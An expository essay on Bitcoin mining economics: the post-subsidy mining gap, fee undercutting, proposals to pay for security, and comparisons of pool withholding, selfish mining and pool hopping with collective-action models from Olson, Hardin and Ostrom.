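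Kim and Seo also found that a gap can make the difficulty unstable. Suppose the subsidy is 0.2 bitcoins, fees still arrive at 0.01 per minute, and running all the machines costs 0.03 per minute. The network then has a steady state with a gap of 2.5 minutes. But if the difficulty starts 4% too high, miners wait longer and need more guesses, and blocks take 11.2 minutes on average. The next adjustment lowers the difficulty too far, so miners hardly wait and blocks take 7.9 minutes. The next three averages are 15.5, 5.7 and 20 minutes, after which the average alternates between 5 and 20.

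Their model predicts this kind of instability whenever there is a gap and the subsidy exceeds the fees that build up in an average interval. They placed Bitcoin close to these conditions in 2022 and 2023 but found no deliberate idle periods in the hashrate data. By their cost estimates, a stable gap would require fees above $135,000 per block, more than 100 times the level in late November 2026.

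### How expensive hardware delays the gap

The formula for the gap takes the number of machines as given. In the long run, however, miners buy machines only if the reward covers the cost of the hardware as well as the power. Suppose running costs are 60% of the total and hardware 40%, as Kılıç and Akar estimate for Bitcoin. If the subsidy is 1.5 and fees add 1 per interval, free entry drives total costs up to 2.5, of which 60%, or 1.5, are running costs. The subsidy alone just covers them, so nobody has a reason to wait. In general, there is no gap as long as:

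subsidy ÷ fees that build up per interval ≥ running costs ÷ hardware costs

Kılıç and Akar's version counts the fees of the cheapest payments as part of the subsidy, because enough of these payments are always waiting to fill a block. Their model also includes better-paying transactions left over from earlier blocks, which shorten some gaps and eliminate others. The table gives their projections, assuming fees stay constant in bitcoins.

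| Assumption | First year with a gap | Gap in 2070 | Hashrate an attacker needs in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs half of hardware costs | 2064 | under half a minute | about 49% |
| 1.5 times hardware costs (their estimate) | 2056 | 2.4 minutes | 43% |
| 3 times | 2052 | 4.0 minutes | 37% |
| 10 times | 2044 | about 6.5 minutes | about 26% |
| No machine enters or leaves after 2026 | 2028 | 9.9 minutes | 1.1% |

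The bottom row is an extreme case. Machines already bought stay in the network for a while after a halving, but some cost more to run than others. The decline of 2025 and 2026 suggests that owners of the least efficient machines would switch them off altogether, which would lower the network's running costs and shorten the gap for everyone else.

| | Miners | Number of machines | Hardware costs | Estimate for Bitcoin |
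|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsten and colleagues | Many tiny ones | Fixed | Left out | A gap once fees are the only reward |
| Tsabary and Eyal | A few large ones | Fixed | Included | A gap from about 2028 |
| Kim and Seo | A few large ones | Fixed | Left out | Close to a gap in 2022 and 2023 |
| Kılıç and Akar | Many tiny ones | Miners enter and leave | Included | A gap from between 2044 and 2064 |

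Much of the difference in dates comes from assumptions about fees. Tsabary and Eyal assumed fees of about one bitcoin per block, the 2018 level, and calculated that gaps would become profitable when the subsidy fell to about the same amount. At 2026 fee levels, the subsidy will not fall to roughly match fees until the 2050s, close to Kılıç and Akar's main estimate.

The price of hardware is harder to predict. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Carlsten, Kalodner and Narayanan expected mining machines to become cheaper and last longer as chips stopped improving. Running costs would then be higher relative to hardware costs, and the gap would appear sooner. Kılıç and Akar therefore warn against trying to make mining hardware cheap, although their model leaves out large miners, who would wait longer than small ones.

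A network can be weak even without a mining gap. If fees fall in bitcoin terms while bitcoin's price rises by 10% a year, Kılıç and Akar find no gap before 2070 unless running costs are ten times hardware costs. Without a gap, miners run their machines all the time, but they have less revenue to spend on them than if fees had not fallen.

### Re-mining a rich block

Fees also give miners a reason to replace a block that someone else has already found. Suppose the latest block collected 100 in fees and another 5 have arrived since. A miner who extends the chain earns 5, while one who replaces the latest block can take 55 and leave 50 unclaimed. The next miner then chooses between two branches of equal length and can collect more by building on the one with 50 left over. Carlsten and colleagues call this strategy undercutting.

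Undercutting works only if some miners settle ties by looking at the fees left over instead of building on the block they saw first. They lose nothing by doing this, so it is plausible that some would. In one equilibrium that Carlsten and colleagues found, miners protect themselves by claiming only part of the available fees, and the backlog of transactions grows without limit. They assumed that a block has room for every waiting transaction. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) describes later work that accounts for limited block size and also recommends leaving some fees for the next miner.

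There are already signs of this behaviour. Thürkauf's *Unruly by Design* reports on a study with Fabian Schär and David Yermack that used records of waiting transactions from 2017 to 2025. When one block's fees were much higher than those available to the next, competing blocks at the same height were more common, and the next block was less likely to appear within the first few seconds. The effect is small while the subsidy makes up most of miners' revenue. Some of the competing blocks may also have been accidental, since the network is busy when fees are high.

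*Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (Lee, 2026) gives a general reason to expect more rule-breaking as the subsidy shrinks. Breaking the rules raises the risk of losing a block, so it is profitable only if the extra gain makes up for that risk. If the risk rises from 1% to 3%, the gain must be at least 0.02/0.97, or 2.1%, of the block reward. That threshold was about $3,900 in late November 2026, and would be about $24 with fees alone. Lee found no lasting increase in suspicious behaviour around the 2024 halving, when the subsidy was still large.

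### Who could pay instead

Bitcoin could keep a permanent subsidy, as Monero and Dogecoin do. Monero pays its miners 0.6 coins per block. Every owner would pay for the subsidy through inflation, so none could free ride. Carlsten and colleagues thought this inflation might be worth accepting for stability. Among the factors Kılıç and Akar studied, only a larger subsidy shortens the gap and increases both the hashrate and the work behind each block.

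If the subsidy stayed at 3.125 bitcoins a block, supply would grow by only 0.8% in the first year and more slowly after that. Peter Todd argued in 2022 that supply would eventually stop growing, because people lose coins. If they lost 0.5% a year, supply would level off at about 33 million.

However, supply would pass the promised limit of 21 million in about 2032. Many people bought bitcoins because of that limit, and raising it requires a hard fork, which users can refuse to join. Owners who rarely send payments would also pay more than they would under fees. A permanent subsidy does not guarantee security either, since Monero already had one when Qubic began its campaign.

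Nakamoto expected demand for block space to rise, which would avoid the need to change the limit. But if a block holds 2,000 payments, the average fee would have to be about $94 to replace today's subsidy, and at that price many users would look for another way to pay. Kılıç and Akar find that fees growing by 10% a year would support a larger network but bring the gap forward from 2056 to 2044.

A minimum fee would help with both problems, because miners could collect it as soon as a round begins. In Lee's simulations, combining a base fee, a fee floor and an adaptive limit on block size makes miners less likely to break the rules. However, users would pay more even when blocks have plenty of room, and a miner could undercut the minimum by secretly refunding part of it.

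Another proposal is to spread fees over time. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes a system in which the miner who finds a block keeps part of the fees and the rest goes into a fund that pays later miners. In the example with no subsidy, if 60% of the fees went into the fund, every block would start with 0.06 bitcoins and the gap would disappear. But the fund does not increase the total users pay, and miners and users could avoid it by arranging payments privately.

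Finally, large owners could mine at a loss to protect the value of their bitcoins. All bitcoins were worth about $1.2 trillion in late November 2026. Suppose a mining programme that loses $1 billion a year would prevent an expected annual loss of 1% of that value, or $12 billion. An owner with 10% of all bitcoins would save $1.2 billion and could justify paying for the whole programme. An owner with 1% would save only $120 million, so would rather someone else paid.

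Even a willing owner would have trouble adding to security while for-profit miners are still active. Suppose the block reward supports 100 units of hashrate at break-even. If large owners add 30, the difficulty rises, everyone else earns less, and over time about 30 units of for-profit hashrate leave, which returns the total to 100. The owners could raise the total only by running more than 100 units themselves, and by then they would have replaced all the for-profit miners.

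## How the cases compare with classic collective-action problems

A bitcoin owner who mines at a loss makes the currency safer for everyone who holds it, but also takes income from every other miner. Every new machine has both effects, whatever its owner's motive. Whether a miner is cooperating or free riding therefore depends on whether one considers the holders or the other miners. The table lists the seven cases. "Dominant" means that refusing to cooperate gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do.

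| Case | Players | Cooperating means | Who benefits | Is refusing dominant? | What has sustained cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware race | Miners | Running fewer machines | Other miners, at users' expense | No, the best amount depends on rivals | Very little; the 2009 agreement lasted five months |
| Switching off | Firms with high costs | Quitting first | Miners who stay | No | Mounting losses |
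| Pool hopping | Members of a pool | Staying through long rounds | Other members | Yes, under the proportional rule | Payment rules that remove the gain |
| Block withholding | Rival pools | Mining honestly | The rival's members and users | Yes, for two pools of 20% that divide their rewards | The cost of attacking, perhaps a tacit truce |
| Oversized pool | Members of the pool | Leaving | Everyone who owns the coin | Nearly, for small members; no, for a large one | Large members, public pressure, a pledge |
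| Checking blocks | Miners | Waiting to check | Users and other miners | No, the risk grows as more miners skip | Lost blocks and the wish to collect fees |
| Paying for security | Users and owners | Paying more than a place in the block costs | All owners | Yes, for almost everyone | The subsidy, which nobody can refuse to pay |

### What one more machine does

In the street-lighting example, each lamp a household buys benefits its neighbours, so they would like it to buy another. Miners, in contrast, would rather other miners did not add machines. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, distinguishes between "inclusive" and "exclusive" groups. A group lobbying for a lower tax is inclusive because a new member helps with the work and takes nothing from the rest. Firms in a market are exclusive because a sale by one is lost to the others, so each would like the others to leave.

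Miners competing for 450 bitcoins a day are what Olson called an exclusive group. He applied the term to a group's objective rather than its members, since the same firms may compete for customers and lobby together for a tariff. Likewise, miners who compete for the block reward share an interest in keeping out invalid blocks.

Users lose protection when the exclusive group cooperates to limit hashrate. When the ten equal miners together spend 405 bitcoins a day, an attacker with the same costs would have to spend about 202 bitcoins to match their hashrate for 12 hours. If the miners agree to run half as many machines, they save 202 bitcoins a day, and the attack costs 101. The miners have cooperated with one another, but to users they are a cartel of free riders, because they still collect the whole subsidy, which every bitcoin owner pays for through dilution, while providing half the protection.

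Bitcoins were worth almost nothing when Nakamoto made the request in 2009, so there was little to steal, and a slower hardware race let more people join. The request therefore does not need to be read as a plot against users, but the same agreement among today's miners would be much harder to defend.

Miners and users also want opposite things when mining becomes unprofitable. Each struggling miner hopes the others will quit, while users are safer if nobody does. In other cases their interests align. Two pools that infiltrate each other lose income, and users lose the hashrate that no longer produces blocks. Users also gain when miners check blocks or leave a pool that is close to a majority, but pool hopping hardly affects them.

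More hashrate is not always better for society either, because it uses more electricity. In *Targeted Nakamoto*, Aronoff (2024) weighs the lower risk of attack against higher power prices and carbon emissions, and concludes that their total cost is lowest at an intermediate hashrate. Under his proposal, the network would cap the miner's reward when hashrate is above a target range and top it up when hashrate is below, adjusting everyone's balance in proportion to keep the total supply on schedule. Aronoff does not say where the range should lie, since that would require putting a price on both attacks and emissions. Topping up the reward could require a hard fork.

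### A commons with a fixed catch

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) describes a herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture, getting nearly the whole gain of +1 and bearing only a fraction of the damage of −1. A miner's incentive looks the same. If a miner with 5% of the hashrate adds a machine that earns 1, the miner's other machines lose about 0.05 and everyone else's lose 0.95.

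A text on common property published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives a version that matches mining exactly. A lake holds *S* fish, which *n* boats divide equally, and renting a boat costs as much as *p* fish. Anyone may fish, so boats keep arriving until each one's catch, *S*/*n*, only just pays the rent. Free entry into mining works the same way, with *R* as the daily reward and *c* as the daily cost of a unit of hashrate:

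number of boats = *S* ÷ *p*

total hashrate = *R* ÷ *c*

If the reward is 450 bitcoins a day and running 1 EH/s costs 0.45 bitcoins a day, hashrate settles at 1,000 EH/s. At that point miners spend the whole reward on machines and power, although one machine could find all the blocks. In the same way, people fishing in an open-access fishery spend the whole value of the fish on boats, although one boat could catch them all.

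The result is less extreme when only a few can enter. In another of the FAO's examples, where the total catch depends on the number of boats, two owners run 67% as many boats as under open access, and ten run 91%. For two and ten equal miners, the figures are 50% and 90%.

Kotchen and Salant (2009), in *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, write the payoff of someone who puts effort *x* into a commons as:

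payoff = *F*(*X*) × *x*/*X* − *c* × *x*

Here *X* is everyone's total effort and *F*(*X*) is the total catch. If *F* is constant, this is the contest model of mining. Kotchen and Salant found that a tax on effort can leave all the fishers better off, even if the government keeps the money, when the fishery is so overfished that less effort brings in enough extra fish. By their condition, a tax on mining would leave equal miners neither better nor worse off, because each of *n* miners earns *R*/*n*² whatever a unit of hashrate costs. A tax that doubled that cost would halve the hashrate without changing their profits.

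Users might not notice much either. An attacker who also paid the tax would have to spend as much as before to match the network, but one who avoided it, for instance by mining in another country, would need to spend only half as much.

Hardin's claim that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" does not apply to mining. Too many cows destroy the grass, but extra mining machines only waste the miners' money, because the difficulty rule keeps the supply of blocks steady. Bitcoin Cash came closest to overgrazing in 2017, when miners switching between chains found thousands of blocks ahead of schedule.

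Surplus hashrate also makes Bitcoin harder to attack. The FAO's text cites a 1994 estimate that Iceland and the European Community could cut their fishing fleets by 40%, and Norway by two thirds, and still catch as many fish. Bitcoin's hashrate could likewise fall by two thirds without reducing the number of coins issued, but an attacker would then need only a third as many machines.

This also limits what can be concluded from Gordon Tullock's work on contests. As Capponi and colleagues note, free entry by equal contestants also uses up the whole prize in his 1967 model. Tullock counted such spending as a loss to society because firms produce nothing by competing for a government favour. Miners face the same payoffs, but their spending makes theft more expensive, so it is wasted only to the extent that users would have been safe enough with less spending.

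Dimitri (2017), in *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest*, found that a miner's decision to take part depends on costs, not the size of the reward. A smaller reward should then lead every miner to scale down but none to quit. In 2025 and 2026, however, owners of old machines apparently switched off first. The model assumes that miners can adjust their computing power freely, so it doesn't account for machines that were already paid for, which kept running and pushed the hashprice below what the oldest machines cost to run.

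Miners often call their competition an arms race. Hardin opened "The Tragedy of the Commons" with the nuclear arms race, quoting two scientists who thought that the rival powers were gaining military strength while losing security. A miner who must buy new machines just to keep up is in a similar position. But unlike the weapons that states use to threaten each other, mining machines protect the users who pay for them.

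### Group size and large members

Olson's main claim was that a large group will not supply itself with a common good, even if all its members would gain, unless somebody forces them or offers a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on what each member does. He called such groups "latent". A group is "privileged" if one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. That happens when:

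the member's fraction of the benefit > total cost ÷ total benefit

Bitcoin's users are what Olson called a latent group when it comes to paying for security. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) calls this problem the "tragedy of the common chain". The subsidy gets around it with both of Olson's solutions, selective incentives and coercion. Miners receive the subsidy only for blocks they find, and owners cannot opt out of the dilution that pays for it. Fees also reward only miners who find blocks, but they involve no such coercion because owners can avoid them by not transacting.

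A large owner could make the group privileged. In the earlier example of a mining programme run at a loss, anyone with more than a twelfth of all bitcoins would gain by paying for it alone. The other owners would then free ride, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large owner could do little about it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a subgroup that provides a good by itself cannot punish free riders by stopping without harming its own interests.

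The same pattern appears when one big firm leaves an oversized pool and the small members keep the benefit. It also appears in the hardware race, where a large miner buys fewer machines because buying more would reduce its own income, and its small rivals earn more as a result.

Olson's analysis of markets shows why a few big miners would not hold back enough to end the race. He found that a firm with no production costs restricts its output only when its share of the market is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For hashrate this elasticity is 1, because total revenue is fixed and any rise in hashrate lowers the hashprice in proportion. A miner with free electricity would therefore hold back a working machine only if it already had the entire network. Positive running costs give large miners some reason for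 restraint, but the ten equal miners still spent 90% of the reward.

Collusion to limit hashrate would also need almost every miner to take part. Olson observed that a single firm outside a cartel can take most of the cartel's gains, and anyone with electricity can mine Bitcoin outside a cartel. His prediction that larger groups do worse holds for miners' restraint, since two equal miners waste half of the reward and a hundred waste 99%. But the less restraint miners show, the more hashrate users get for the same subsidy.

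Olson's reasoning applies less well to checking blocks. The pools that built on unchecked blocks in 2015, F2Pool and AntPool, were among the largest, although large members should have had the most to lose. Olson assumed that a good costs the same whoever provides it. But a pool gives up mining time while it waits for a check, which costs a large pool more than a small one. Because this cost grows along with the benefit of checking, size gives a pool no special reason to check.

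Group size can also mislead, because Olson's criterion is whether members notice each other's actions. Bitcoin has few enough large pools for them to watch one another closely, but a pool that infiltrates another with 1% of the network's mining power to withhold blocks can stay hidden for months. Withholding can therefore be almost as hard to trace among a few well-known pools as in a large group.

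### Exit, thresholds and the stag hunt

Each day of the war of attrition between two struggling mining firms is almost the same as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither driver swerves, both suffer the worst result. The difference is that a firm that closes earns 0 whatever the other does, while a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too.

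A player of Chicken can try to win by making it impossible to swerve. Michael Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, treats such commitments as risky. A mining firm might sign a long electricity contract to convince its rival that it will stay. If the rival has signed one too, neither can leave, and both keep losing money.

Oversized pools at first suggest a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. The textbook *Making Good Choices* compares the game to group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes.

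GHash.IO's members were not in this position, because in the 55-member example five exits were enough and a sixth member did better to stay. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that old stories of neglected commons, including one by Aristotle and one by Hume, fit a "Voting Game" better than a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or a stag hunt. In that game, as in an election, one person's effort matters only if it tips the result. Several of his explanations for failure would also fit the pool. Members may expect enough others to act, there may be too many of them for one member's choice to matter, or they may get a private benefit from doing nothing, such as GHash.IO's free service.

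The stag hunt does describe another danger, a pool that mines selfishly. Suppose the pool never wins a tie, so that selfish mining pays only above a third of the hashrate. The formula of Eyal and Sirer gives what a machine earns, compared with 1 if everyone were honest:

| Pool's fraction of hashrate | Machine in the pool | Machine outside |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 1.21 | 0.86 |

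Staying out of the pool is best if few miners have joined, and joining is best if many have, so both situations are stable. If everyone joined, they would divide the same reward in a coin that had probably lost some of its value. This is a stag hunt in which honest mining is the cooperative outcome, and it lasts as long as miners trust each other not to join the pool. That is a good reason to limit pools well before they reach a third of the network's mining power.

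Changes to Bitcoin's rules can fail because users don't coordinate. In an example from the FAO's text, two users of a shared resource earn 2 each with an old technique and 3 each with a new one, which works only if both adopt it. They may both keep the old one, even though neither would gain by cheating. A fix for block withholding that requires every user to upgrade faces this coordination problem and opposition from people who think the threat of withholding is useful.

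### How many miners have to check

In the standard theory of public goods, the total supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other cases. In a weakest-link good, such as a chain or a flood wall, the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets. In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their neglect, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this.

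Hashrate follows the standard theory, since the defence against an attacker depends on the total. Finding an invalid block is closer to a best-shot good, because one miner who discovers a bad signature can point to it and anyone can quickly confirm the error. A single careful miner could in principle warn the whole network, so each has reason to leave the job to someone else. *PREStO* (2019) calls this the "pass-the-bucket" problem, in which blockchain participants push costly tasks onto one another. Some pools did this in 2015 when they copied their rivals' choice of block and left the checking to them.

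But a warning has no effect unless miners with more than half of the hashrate act on it. Block checking therefore combines a best-shot task, finding the error, with a threshold task, rejecting the block. Because of this threshold, skipping the check is not a dominant strategy.

Monero's volunteers supplied a purer best-shot good, since once one of them had published a block that Qubic was hiding, nobody else needed to. They worked unpaid. If a few people cared enough about Monero to do the work alone, this fits Olson's privileged group better than Hirshleifer's pessimistic prediction. Qubic depended on a weakest-link good, because its blocks stayed secret only if no participant leaked them, and its opponents could join as participants.

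Hirshleifer thought that disasters bring out unselfish behaviour because everyone's effort becomes essential, as in a weakest-link good. The exodus from GHash.IO in June 2014 looks a little like this, but no small member's exit was essential. Those who left out of concern for Bitcoin must have had some other reason to act on it, or have overestimated how much their own exit mattered.

### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

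Hardin's remedy for the commons was either private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for a long time. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists what they had in common. The table applies five of these principles to mining.

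| Condition | Open pool | Closed pool | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No, anyone can open an account | Yes | No, anyone can mine |
| Benefits match costs | Mostly, if the payment rule prevents hopping | Yes | Yes, rewards follow hashrate |
| Users help make the rules | Rarely, but they can leave | If the members agree on it | Partly, since each user can refuse a change |
| Monitoring | Good for partial proofs, poor for withheld blocks | Good, since members know each other | Good for blocks, poor for who controls the hashrate |
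| Graduated sanctions | Lost pay or expulsion, which a new account can evade | Possible, from a warning to expulsion | None, a rejected block costs the whole reward |

Closed pools meet these conditions best, so Eyal expected them to survive if pools attacked each other by withholding blocks. But they work because they are small and turn most people away, so they cannot offer steady pay to millions of strangers. Open pools mainly fail to set boundaries and monitor members, and these failures are connected because the manager cannot tell who owns an account.

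The network as a whole deliberately has no boundaries. If the existing miners could keep newcomers out, they could hold back hashrate and raise their profits, or refuse some users' payments without fear of being replaced. Bitcoin's users therefore need mining to stay open to outsiders, whereas Ostrom's fishers had to exclude outsiders to protect the fish.

The network can allow open entry because its rules replace much of the work that the resource users Ostrom studied had to do themselves. Villagers who shared a forest had to agree on how much to cut, decide who was entitled to what, and watch each other. In the network, the difficulty rule sets the total reward miners can collect, the block reward divides it in proportion to work, and the hash of a block proves that someone did the work. Anyone can check a block and reject it if it is invalid, so the network needs no paid guards as long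 as enough people do check.

These rules replace only some of the institutions that Ostrom described. They cap the number of coins but not the number of machines. They cannot show whether a pool member has thrown away a block, whether a miner has checked one, or whether two pools have the same owner. Miners still depend on trust, pledges or threats mostly for things the rules cannot measure. The penalties are also the same whether or not a miner meant to cheat. BTC Nuggets lost its whole block in 2015 because it had not upgraded its software.

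Communication also helps people manage a commons. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* reports experiments in which isolated, anonymous people overused a common resource, and letting them communicate reduced the overuse. Miners have tried talking, with mixed results. Nakamoto's appeal on the forum held for about five months, until someone who had no reason to feel bound by it published better code. The London meeting of 2014 concerned a single pool with a known owner, and that pool stayed under the limit it announced.

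### Objections to the comparison

Many of these classifications count a miner's income in coins and treat the coin's price as given. Aronoff describes work by Pagnotta in which hashrate and price reinforce each other. More hashrate makes the network safer, traders then pay more for the coin, and the higher reward attracts more hashrate. In that case, a new machine also brings other miners some benefit.

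Suppose that 1% more hashrate raises the coin's price by *e*%. A small miner's new machine then reduces the other miners' income by a fraction 1 − *e* of what it earns, so they would gain from newcomers only if *e* were above 1. If doubling the hashrate raised the price by 10%, *e* would be about 0.14, and the others would lose 86% of what the machine earns, rather than the 100% they would lose at a fixed price. Miners as a group would want to spend 14% of the reward on mining, but free entry would still make them spend all of it. The price matters far more when a single event can move it sharply, as GHash.IO's majority seemed to do.

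Reputation can also change a payoff. A pool with 20% of the network that divides up its rewards gains about one bitcoin a day from a one-sided withholding attack. If it charges a 4% fee, it takes in about 3.6 bitcoins a day in fees, so losing 30% of its members if the attack were discovered would cost it slightly more than the attack brings in. The risk of losing members deters only attackers who expect to be caught, and it doesn't deter a project like Qubic that advertises its attacks.

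Many miners are also companies with contracts, shareholders and lenders, and unlike the players in these games, they do not make a new choice each day. A firm that must pay for electricity even if it doesn't use it saves nothing by switching off. Its rivals know its name and can sue it, and listed firms publish their hashrate. These features should make cooperation easier than it was among strangers on a forum in 2009. But an open agreement between competing firms to cut production would probably break competition law in many countries, for the same reason users would object to it.

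Writers apply the prisoner's dilemma to mining too freely. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) describes mutual withholding as a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (2025) notes that a larger pool can sometimes escape it by using forks. The FAO's text explains that a commons in general has no dominant strategy, since the best number of boats depends on how many others are fishing.

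The label matters because each kind of problem suggests a different remedy. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for defecting or a payment rule that removes the temptation. Players in a stag hunt need only a reason to trust each other, and firms in a war of attrition need some way to settle who quits first. None of these remedies would have worked on Qubic's miners, who had no common interest with Monero's users, so the users could only make the attack more expensive or less rewarding.
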